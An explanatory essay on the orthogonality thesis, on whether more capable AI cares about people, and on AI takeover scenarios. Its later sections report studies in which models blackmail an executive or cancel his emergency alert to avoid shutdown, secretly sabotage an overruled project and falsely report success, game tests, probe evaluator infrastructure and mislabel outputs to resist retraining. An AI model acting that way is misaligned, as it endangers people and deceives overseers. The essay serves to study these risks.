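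People already use their intelligence to pursue goals that are not their own. Many would do almost anything with a gun to their head, and the threat would not make them less intelligent. Armstrong suggests combining the threatened person and the gunman in one program, in which a simple component measures progress towards a goal and punishes the clever component if there is none.

His most persuasive argument involves an *oracle*, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about what would happen. Somebody could connect it to a much simpler AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The simpler AI would query the oracle about how many paperclips each plan would produce, then carry out the plan that produced the most. Together, the two would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser.

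Someone who accepts the argument from moral knowledge could object that the oracle would know right from wrong and refuse to help. But any superintelligence has to be able to predict the results of its own actions, and the objection implies that nobody could ever use this ability for a bad goal, however hard they tried. Armstrong also considers having a committee of human-level AIs supervise a superintelligence to keep it working towards a chosen goal, but he admits that this would fail if the superintelligence could trick any committee.

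Armstrong distinguishes two ways of denying the thesis. One is to claim that some goals are impossible for any superintelligence people could design, which he finds less implausible. The other is to claim that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals, even if their designers foresaw this and did everything they could to prevent it. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. Stockfish has played at a superhuman level for years without doing so, but it represents nothing outside the game, which makes it an easier case than an AI that has read all of moral philosophy.

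### Good at ethics, and unmoved

It seems natural that someone cleverer would also be better at ethics. Dung's short summary, also titled *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives an example from Aaronson, who observes that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. Most of the outstanding scientists soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler.

However, many of those scientists were Jewish, and the regime would have persecuted them whatever they thought of it. Armstrong's own list includes Philipp Lenard, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who became an ardent Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, a Japanese army doctor who ran lethal experiments on prisoners. Neither list is a random sample, so neither shows how closely intelligence and morality are related.

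Dung takes more careful versions of the objection from other philosophers. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if people can ask themselves whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence can too, and it would see that making paperclips is not a sensible goal. Peter Railton suggests that learning what matters morally and learning about everything else may depend on each other. If so, removing an AI's moral sensitivity would damage the rest of its mind. Railton says that moral abilities would tend to come with intelligence, but not that an amoral superintelligence is impossible.

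Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis concerns goals, not abilities. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in history, flawlessly answer questions about what it ought to do, and be perfectly able to reconsider its goal. But if it wants only paperclips, it has no reason to adopt a better goal, just as Omohundro's chess robot had no reason to take up checkers.

Yet people do change their deepest goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that the human equivalent of an AI's final goal may be a basic drive, such as the need for food or oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. A hunger striker, for example, still wants to eat. Alternatively, AI may differ from people because something other than reasoning fixes its goals.

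Bostrom's other explanation is that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. The same could be true of an AI that came out of training with vague and conflicting aims. Dung's reply is therefore strongest for an AI with one clear goal. An AI with vague and conflicting aims might well revise them, but it would have only those aims to guide the revision, and they might or might not include concern for people.

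### What internalism proves

Dung's reply assumes that an AI can know what is right without being motivated to do it. Internalists deny this, but many say only that a moral judgement motivates anyone who is psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Dung sets these weaker versions of internalism aside and grants the strongest, that every sincere moral judgement motivates whoever makes it.

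He then considers the *amoralist*, a person who understands morality very well in theory but is completely unmoved by it. An example is a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and cheats everyone he meets. Strong internalists accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that he sincerely judges cheating to be wrong. They think he uses the word "wrong" without fully meaning it, or reports what other people call wrong.

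Internalism likewise allows for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the AI was not making a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

The argument from moral knowledge thus confuses being able to say which acts are wrong, and why, with sincerely judging them to be wrong. A superintelligence could probably do the first, but internalism does not imply that this ability would motivate it. Sincere judgement does motivate, by definition, but nobody has shown that intelligence is enough to produce it. The same is true of full understanding as Pearce defines it.

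Some realists believe that moral truths would move any rational being that grasped them. This is a stronger claim than saying that we shouldn't use the word "judgement" for the views of someone unmoved by them. Yudkowsky calls the stronger claim "universalist moral internalism" and accepts that it contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Its defenders can say that a paperclip maximiser isn't really intelligent, or doesn't truly understand right and wrong, but withholding those words would not protect anyone from it. The view would offer protection only if it predicted that an amoral mind is worse at something it needs in order to be dangerous.

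The evidence on this from psychopathic people is mixed. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses an experiment in which Aharoni and colleagues asked people to sort misdeeds into those that are morally wrong and those that merely break a convention. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers. Psychopathy as a whole did not predict worse performance, although its emotional component did. The researchers had made the task easier by telling participants that half of the misdeeds belonged in each group.

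*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) reports the result stated in its title. One explanation, in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, is that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but are not motivated enough to act on it. However, *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathy affects judgements about causing emotional distress, and argues that standard moral dilemmas miss this because people can solve them by abstract reasoning.

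Railton may be right that some moral perception depends on feeling, but an AI could be good at engineering or strategy without perceiving distress as people do. Psychopathic people also seem to keep much of their ability to reason about right and wrong.

### Whether learning requires good values

According to Dung, refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a mind cannot have or learn certain abilities unless it has particular goals. He sees some evidence against such a requirement in reinforcement learning, in which developers choose a reward function and train a system to score as highly as possible on it. Developers can use almost any reward function, provided the rewards are not too rare. Some systems have learned to collect points in video games by moving in circles endlessly, which takes skill but serves no useful purpose.

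Dung calls these reasons tentative. Nobody knows whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills regardless of which reward it was trained on. Turner's objection that rewards need not become a network's goal also applies here, but it is hardly reassuring, because a harmless reward could then still produce a harmful goal. And language models get much of their ability by learning to predict human writing before any reinforcement learning begins.

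Heylighen makes the kind of argument that Dung asks for, based on how language models learn. A mind cannot compare every possible plan, so it needs a sense of what is relevant. Language models acquire this sense from human writing, and Heylighen argues that they absorb human values in the process. He imagines asking one to design a system that maximises paperclip production. He thinks there is no chance that it would propose using human flesh, even if it knew how to turn living tissue into paperclips, except perhaps because it had read about Bostrom's thought experiment.

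This is a good explanation of why a language model's plans are usually humane. But a sense of relevance does not have to be a moral sense. A poisoner also ignores countless irrelevant possibilities and considers the dose. Heylighen thinks published texts are highly unlikely to contain plans for murder, but this overlooks crime fiction and military history. An AI could also cause deaths without considering a monstrous idea. In the scenario in which solar panels gradually replace farmland, each step is an ordinary business decision.

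### From what could exist to what developers will build

Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Armstrong says real developers will aim for a narrow range of goals, so for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence will not guarantee good goals.

The name "orthogonality thesis" makes the claim easy to mistake for a stronger one. People can take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", so that an AI's intelligence would give no information about its goals. Armstrong's wording sometimes encourages this reading, as when he says that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on what an agent might want. Since most possible goals don't involve people, this reading makes disaster seem almost certain.

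That conclusion doesn't follow, because the chance of disaster also depends on how developers choose the AI's goal. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 999 of every 1,000 possible goals would lead a superintelligence to kill everyone. If developers picked a goal at random, the chance of disaster would be 99.9%. If they had a method that produced a harmless goal nine times in ten, the chance would be 10%, even though the range of possible goals would be the same. We can't infer from the thesis how good their method is.

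There are reasons to think the developers' method will be better than chance. Nearly all of them want to stay alive, and they can test and retrain a system while it is weak. They may also build AIs that perform limited services instead of pursuing grand goals. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to create an AI that wanted only to count grains of sand than one with humanlike values. Since then, the most successful way to build AI with general ability has been to train it on human writing, which at least teaches it how people talk about their values.

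Tarsney's more modest version of the thesis is that training a very capable AI does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare or "the objective moral good". This version still matters because, as Yudkowsky explains, it implies that people could build a kind AI, but that if they tried and failed, the AI would not automatically decide to be kind. Estimating how likely they are to fail requires separate evidence about training.

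### Does compassion grow with intelligence?

Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades on building human-level AI, argues in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) that intelligence and compassion grow together in practice, though he concedes that "in theory" an arbitrarily intelligent mind could have an arbitrarily stupid set of values. He says that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more caring, and that humans, who are more intelligent still, care about a wider range of creatures because their intelligence lets them empathise with beings unlike themselves. He sees the same pattern, to a limited extent, in language models.

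This is the right kind of claim because it is about probability. The orthogonality thesis cannot refute it, since intelligence and kindness could be strongly correlated even if exceptions are possible.

All living mammals descend from ancestors that fed their young on milk, so comparing thousands of mammal species with thousands of reptile species is closer to making one observation than thousands. Similarly, ten red-haired siblings are not ten independent clues to what causes red hair. Those ancestors' habit of caring for their young could explain mammals' warmth toward others just as well as their intelligence does.

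*The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (Burkart, Allon and colleagues, 2014) compared 15 primate species, controlling for shared ancestry. The researchers gave 24 groups, including three groups of kindergarten children, a device with which one member could deliver food to the others without getting any itself. How much a species' members cared for infants that were not their own predicted how often they helped far better than any other factor tested, including brain size. Among the non-human primates, species with larger brains helped slightly less, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for infant care. Lion tamarins, monkeys about the size of a squirrel, delivered food in nearly every trial of their last regular session.

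The study had few species to compare, brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, and delivering food is only one form of kindness. Still, other evidence also separates helpfulness from intelligence. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, which disputes a wider theory that shared infant care led to large human brains, notes that tamarins and marmosets have small brains for their size. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists experiments that found helpful tendencies in rats and pinyon jays but not in chimpanzees or ravens. Experiments also did not find these tendencies in meerkats, which raise their young together, so shared care doesn't fully explain helpfulness either.

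Violence also does not fit a simple link between intelligence and compassion. In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) examined 1,024 mammal species and found that, on average, about 0.3% of deaths were caused by members of the same species. From humans' place in the family tree, they estimated a rate of 2% for our species and a similar rate for the common ancestor of all primates. Killing within a species is frequent among primates but uncommon among whales, and chimpanzees differ sharply from their close relatives, bonobos. However, how often animals kill is an imperfect guide to their compassion. *Origins of violence* distinguishes mild from lethal aggression in primates and concludes that the two evolved separately.

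How language models' moral judgment changes with size depends on what researchers measure. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations on life-and-death dilemmas and found that larger models came closer to human preferences. The distance from human preferences was proportional to model size to the power of −0.10, so a model 1,000 times larger would be about half as far away. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models.

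In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave models a survey about the values behind moral judgements and found that more capable models' answers differed more from those of a representative sample of people. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested models from early 2025 and found that those trained with more computing power knew more facts but were less honest when pressured to lie.

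Even where more capable models do give better moral answers, intelligence may not be the reason. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), attribute the correlation largely to the money and effort that companies spend on safety training. They say that capable models do not show the same alignment if they never had this training or if somebody has removed it. Goertzel rightly takes it as a hopeful sign that training can influence a model's values, but training can presumably also give a model bad values.

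Goertzel has a better argument than the correlation. He points out that people won't choose an AI at random from all possible minds, but will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. This is a reasonable ground for hope, but it depends on what developers do, not on intelligence alone. Goertzel seems to agree, since he wants AI designed for reflection and moral agency. He thinks designs that pursue only narrow rewards, such as predicting the next word or maximising a company's profit, are less likely to turn out well.

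In nine experiments with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett found that people infer both moral competence and moral motivation from a machine's intelligence. In two of the pilot studies, participants rated an AI comparable to current models, then read that a breakthrough had rapidly made it more intelligent. They then rated it as more moral, but also more dangerous.

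## Do today's AI systems act on what they know people want?

Until large language models, no AI understood people's wishes well enough for anyone to test whether it would act on them. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could give sensible answers to ethical questions and work out what people meant by badly worded requests, although it was far too weak to overpower anybody.

### The dispute over GPT-4

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. His argument concerned what MIRI calls *value identification*, which means giving people an explicit function that rates how good or bad any outcome is. This task falls between understanding human values and caring about them. An AI could understand human values without giving anyone such a function, because it might lie or keep quiet. Barnett did not claim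 that MIRI's researchers had expected AI to fail to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about those values.

In 2017 Soares illustrated the difficulty with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares thought this was a fairly realistic picture of AI, because the broom's objective left out other things Mickey wanted. GPT-4 would not recommend flooding the room. Barnett expected developers would soon be able to ask such a model about any outcome and get roughly the answer an ordinary person would give.

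He suspected that MIRI had overrated the difficulty because it expected AI to master language only just before becoming dangerous, too late to help. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted AI would be so good with language so early.

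Yudkowsky replied, as in his note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, that he was concerned with an AI's preferences, not its predictions. He had stressed how complicated human wishes are because this makes them harder to get into an AI's preferences. In his view, progress on prediction helps about as much as smoother ball bearings help someone building a perpetual motion machine. Soares had also long said that most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at any chosen goal at all.

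Barnett is right that developers no longer have to write down everything people value, but they still have to get an AI to pursue it.

One commenter on Barnett's post explained why better understanding might not even make good goals more likely. Training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the rewards. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI that knows little about the world needs 100 bits of information to specify human values as its goal, and 60 bits to specify a harmful goal that would earn the same rewards. Better knowledge might reduce these figures to 50 and 10. Human values would then be much easier to specify, but the harmful goal would still be 40 bits simpler.

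Another commenter challenged the pessimists to say how they knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own. The challenge is fair. Developers first trained GPT-4 to predict text, but that does not settle what motives, if any, the resulting network has. The best response is to observe what models do when acting on people's wishes would mean giving something up.

### An executive in a server room

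In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that put 16 language models from several companies into simulated offices. Peter Salib (2025) describes the set-up in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. Each model handled a fictional company's email, and in some versions it also had a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. The emails it read showed that an executive, Kyle, was about to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Five leading models from five companies tried to blackmail him in 79% to 96% of runs.

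In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. According to Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie*, the model had this power so it could stop false alarms, such as during drills, and its instructions explicitly forbade misuse.

The models cancelled the alert about 60% of the time on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that stopping the alert was "severe" but would prevent Kyle from carrying out the shutdown. Kyle's death was useful for that purpose, and the model gave his life too little weight to let the alert go out. Nothing in its reasoning suggests that it hated him.

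In control runs that gave the models no reason to misbehave, none attempted blackmail, and one leaked confidential information once in a hundred runs. The models sometimes misbehaved even when told what people wanted. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* reports that the researchers added instructions such as "do not jeopardize human safety", which made harmful behaviour less common but did not stop it.

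*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes a gap between what models know and what they do. Models that had done well on ordinary tests of safety and moral judgement misbehaved when they had both the power to act and a goal that conflicted with other people's.

There are good reasons not to read the 60% as the chance that an AI would let someone die in a real office. Anthropic itself called the server-room scenario "extremely contrived" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The researchers also closed off gentler options. In some versions, emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, so the model had little reason to try persuasion.

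The models may also have recognised the scenario as a test. When the researchers asked them to consider that possibility before acting, the models did less harm in the runs where they suspected a test. Salib infers that models may behave worse in real life than in experiments. That is possible, but a model that thinks a scenario is fiction might also do harm because the story seems to call for it.

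### What newer models do

Anthropic's researchers now favour something like that last explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude 4 treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would be expected to. Nearly all its safety training was on ordinary chats, which gave it little guidance on how to behave as an agent with tools. When the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude, it misbehaved more often.

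Anthropic changed its training, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, though these tests did not include the server-room scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) also found no harmful actions when it repeated the blackmail and corporate-espionage scenarios on several companies' models. However, the experiment was small, some answers hit the length limit before the model reached a decision, and the scenarios had been public for about a year. The paper calls for harder and less public tests.

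Researchers looked for new kinds of misbehaviour and found them. In one scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent works on a research project at an AI company. The team wants to remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. The agent has objected, and the project leader has overruled it.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would restart it. So it replaced the file that controlled the change with zeros, which would make the training appear to work while changing nothing, and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted this only when the project leader asked a series of precise questions. In eight more runs, it interfered but told the team. Only one of the other 11 models tested interfered secretly, and it did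 so once.

In another scenario, a company founder has paid himself $35,000 and wants to hide this from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records to help him in all 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The models that helped did what their user wanted at the investors' expense, so a model's obedience to one person is poor evidence that it cares about people in general.

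Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures. They searched for scenarios in which models would fail, often adjusting a scenario to a particular model, so another model might fail in a version they did not try. In 12 of the 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated a remark that it might be in a test.

### Earning the score by forbidden means

*Reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by means the user would reject, is a more ordinary way of ignoring people's wishes and does not require a scenario in which an AI is threatened. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, gives an example. METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a calculation. The model wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring system had already worked out, and it disabled the mechanism the system needed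 to time the program correctly.

METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks o3 consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding explains some of the behaviour but not all of it. On one task METR added instructions to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

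Cheating was rare on most tasks. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large collection of tasks, although on one task in another collection it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that models may see some tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are welcome. This is plausible for computer security puzzles, but harder to believe when the model has been told not to cheat.

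The problem has persisted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) monitored five models for cheating in cybersecurity tests, where they had to break into certain simulated systems and leave others alone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five sometimes tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. One model, given a task that a configuration error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure.

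More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to cheat, which suggests that training mattered more than ability. When AISI later asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

Similar behaviour has had effects outside simulations. AISI describes another test with internet access in which a human maintainer had to refuse malicious code that an AI agent had submitted. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

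### How cheating spreads

AI agents that behave well alone may not do so around other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. It could submit correct code, report the fault, or, against its instructions, write code designed to pass the faulty test.

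In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In the next, agents in teams could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where no submissions were marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

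The agents may have taken acceptance as permission, in which case they partly misjudged what people wanted. When lone agents were told that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. But permission cannot be the whole explanation. After an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 172 agents saw the cheats in the record, which showed them a method that worked, and 59 of them cheated too.

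Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating in the networks by warning that the test was faulty. After three rounds, the cheating rate was 12% when they gave these warnings, compared with 30% when they said nothing.

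Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites another study in which an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Still, the result shows that a model can follow a rule it understands even when it sees an easy way to break it.

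### The case that models do care

Joe Carlsmith thinks pessimists neglect evidence like Opus 5.5's behaviour. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, he complains that people treat each case of strange or harmful behaviour as a sign that AI is hard to align, but learn nothing from the many cases in which models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

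Carlsmith gives a reason to expect AI systems to have good motives. Language models learn human concepts such as honesty and harm very early in training, which he thinks makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. He also observes that when models misbehave, they mostly do so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or preventing what they regard as harm. He had yet to see a worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal. The evidence from 2026 largely fits this. Gemini, for example, sabotaged the research project because it objected to what the project would do to another model.

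Such a motive need not be the same as a human's to be useful. Image classifiers can make mistakes that no person would, but people still find them reliable enough for many purposes. Carlsmith expects that AI motives might work similarly. He cares most about *inhibition*, a reluctance to take certain kinds of action whatever they would achieve. For example, a person who refuses to lie won't tell one lie even to save herself from telling five later.

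Inhibition differs from care as the formula U = G + w × H defines it. A model with strong inhibitions might refuse to cancel Kyle's alert because that would be killing him, but make no effort to rescue him if the alert failed by itself. Its refusal would save him in the first case even if w, the weight it gave his survival, were zero.

Carlsmith accepts that inhibitions can fail, because an AI that will not lie may still find a harmful plan that involves no lies, and a more powerful AI will have more such plans available. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but shares their alarm at having to rely on the strange motives of machines smarter than people.

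### Training a model to have values

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have and is used in training. An earlier version was a list of separate principles. The new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for a few especially serious matters. Anthropic asks Claude to put safety, which mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight, before ethics when the two conflict, because training may have left the model with bad values that nobody has noticed. Anthropic is thus trying to make Claude care, while keeping human oversight as a safeguard in case that fails.

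Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that training examples reduce misbehavior more when they include reasons. The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that misbehaved in 22% of runs across the tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing. Training it on thousands of examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

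They got equally good results from a much smaller set of conversations in which a human faced a moral dilemma and the AI gave advice. Unlike in the tests, the AI had no dilemma of its own and nothing to gain. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The models that could best answer open questions about the constitution's values also tended to blackmail less, so they had done more than memorise the text.

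Khursheed and colleagues found that later training can override values of this kind. They trained a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a constitution that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests that they had rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through this training, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the same model without a constitution. By the end, the two rates were almost the same.

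The constitution had a lasting effect on the model's excuses. The model with the constitution argued that its rules did not apply before 92% of its harmful answers, for example because a shiv, a makeshift knife, is "just a small weapon". The model without a constitution did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Including a reason for the rules in the constitution made little difference. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's results, but the reason given for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which has little to do with caring about the people who might get hurt.

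### Telling care from good training

If developers trained a model to care, its care would also be trained behaviour, so the fact that training produced a model's good behaviour does not show whether the model cares. It is more useful to contrast a model that cares with one that has learned to behave well only in familiar situations or, like the con artist, only when good behaviour serves its other aims.

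Unfamiliar situations therefore provide better evidence than familiar ones. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. The two models' blackmail scores were similar and did not reveal this difference. Test results can also mislead if a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, and Kutasov and colleagues accept that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

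Researchers can also change an action's consequences while keeping everything else the same. Lynch and colleagues did this with Claude models that had to judge whether another AI had obeyed its operator. In every transcript, the other AI had refused, for instance because the operator wanted help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when told that developers would use the correct label to train such refusals out of future models, and 3.3% of the time when told that the label "compliant" would have that effect.

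This is fairly strong evidence that something in the model gives weight to consequences beyond its task. But an AI can have humane values and still not do what people want. Because of those consequences, the model gave a false answer to people who had asked for a true one. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases even when the researchers let it decline to answer.

A similar experiment could estimate how much a model cares about human life. If H counts survivors, and a model gives up 3 points on its other goals to save one person but refuses to give up 5, then w lies between 3 and 5. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many kinds of goals and dangers, since a single result might reflect a learned rule about emergencies. A result would also mean little if the model knew nobody was really in danger.

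Examining a model's internal activity might help answer this question. Vaid trained a detector on the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), the model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label, though the margins of error overlapped. A similar detector could look for signs that a model represents a person's death as bad while it is choosing what to do, and not only when someone asks for its opinion. Researchers would then have to alter that internal activity and check whether the choice changed, because a model might represent a death as bad without that affecting its choice.

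## Must an AI be superintelligent to be lethal?

In Anthropic's simulation, the models that cancelled a trapped executive's emergency alert were far from superintelligent. They could let him die because the researchers had given them control of the alert. Uber's self-driving software was much less capable, but it was able to kill a pedestrian in Tempe because it was driving a car.

Whether an AI can kill a few people depends more on what it controls than on how intelligent it is. Sienicki and Sienicki list four things besides cognitive ability that affect how much power an AI has: how freely it can act without approval, the resources it can use, the authority people have delegated to it, and its connections to other systems. A system that dispatches ambulances can kill someone with a simple error, while a brilliant one that only answers questions about number theory probably can't. An AI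 may also cause a death without acting itself, if a doctor follows its bad advice.

Killing millions of people is harder, because people usually respond after the first few deaths, as Uber did when it changed its software. An AI would have to overpower them, do its damage in many places before they could react, or have people's help.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. He imagines an AI, arriving in about 2036, that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the company that trained it could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies.

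The number of copies equals the computation used in training divided by the computation one copy needs in a year. For example, if training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year, the computing power that trained the system could run roughly 300 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies, using figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, so their number might soon reach billions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes fewer but faster copies, with millions working at 10 to 100 times human speed on computer clusters of the size he projects for about 2027.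 Even one million copies at that speed might do the work of 10 million to 100 million people, although slow software and the physical world could hold them back.

Karnofsky thinks we should worry about these AI workers even though they have no bodies and people could switch off their servers. He argues that we should worry just as we should if an equally large population of skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He expects that so many AIs, working throughout the economy, would find some way to protect themselves from shutdown, though he admits his account of how is speculative. He also doubts that competition between companies would help, because AIs built by rivals could still side with one another against people. There might be warning signs, but he points out that people in revolutions very quickly start fighting once they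 see a chance of winning.

The threat depends largely on whether the copies would cooperate. Karnofsky assumes that they want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it, and leaves the reasons for other posts. Copies that all wanted the same future would have a strong reason to work together. But if each copy wanted only to finish its own task, they would have no more reason to cooperate than 300 million employees of different firms. Vaid's experiments showed that AI agents pick up cheating from one another, which is very different from carrying out a joint plan in secret.

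*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique of Karnofsky's post, questions whether people could manage hundreds of millions of radically new AI workers arriving within about a year, or find uses for them outside certain sectors. These problems could slow the growth of the AI population. But the critique still treats an AI takeover as plausible and doubts that it would require so many AIs. A weaker AI might even have more reason to kill people, because it would have fewer other ways to make itself safe from them.

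MIRI doubts that AI would stay at human level for long. It expects weak AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, which fairly describes today's models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimates of the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The figure is doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that pace it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in less than two years.

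The same models are weaker when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks also exaggerate what models can do in real work. He takes the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, based on benchmark scores, and compares it with what OpenAI and Google found in their own internal work. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

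A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. Overpowering humanity would probably take months of work against opponents who adapt, with no known correct answers to check against. Today's models cannot do everything a remote worker can, so Karnofsky's argument does not apply to them, but it is not safe to assume that this will remain true until 2036.

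### One fault in many places

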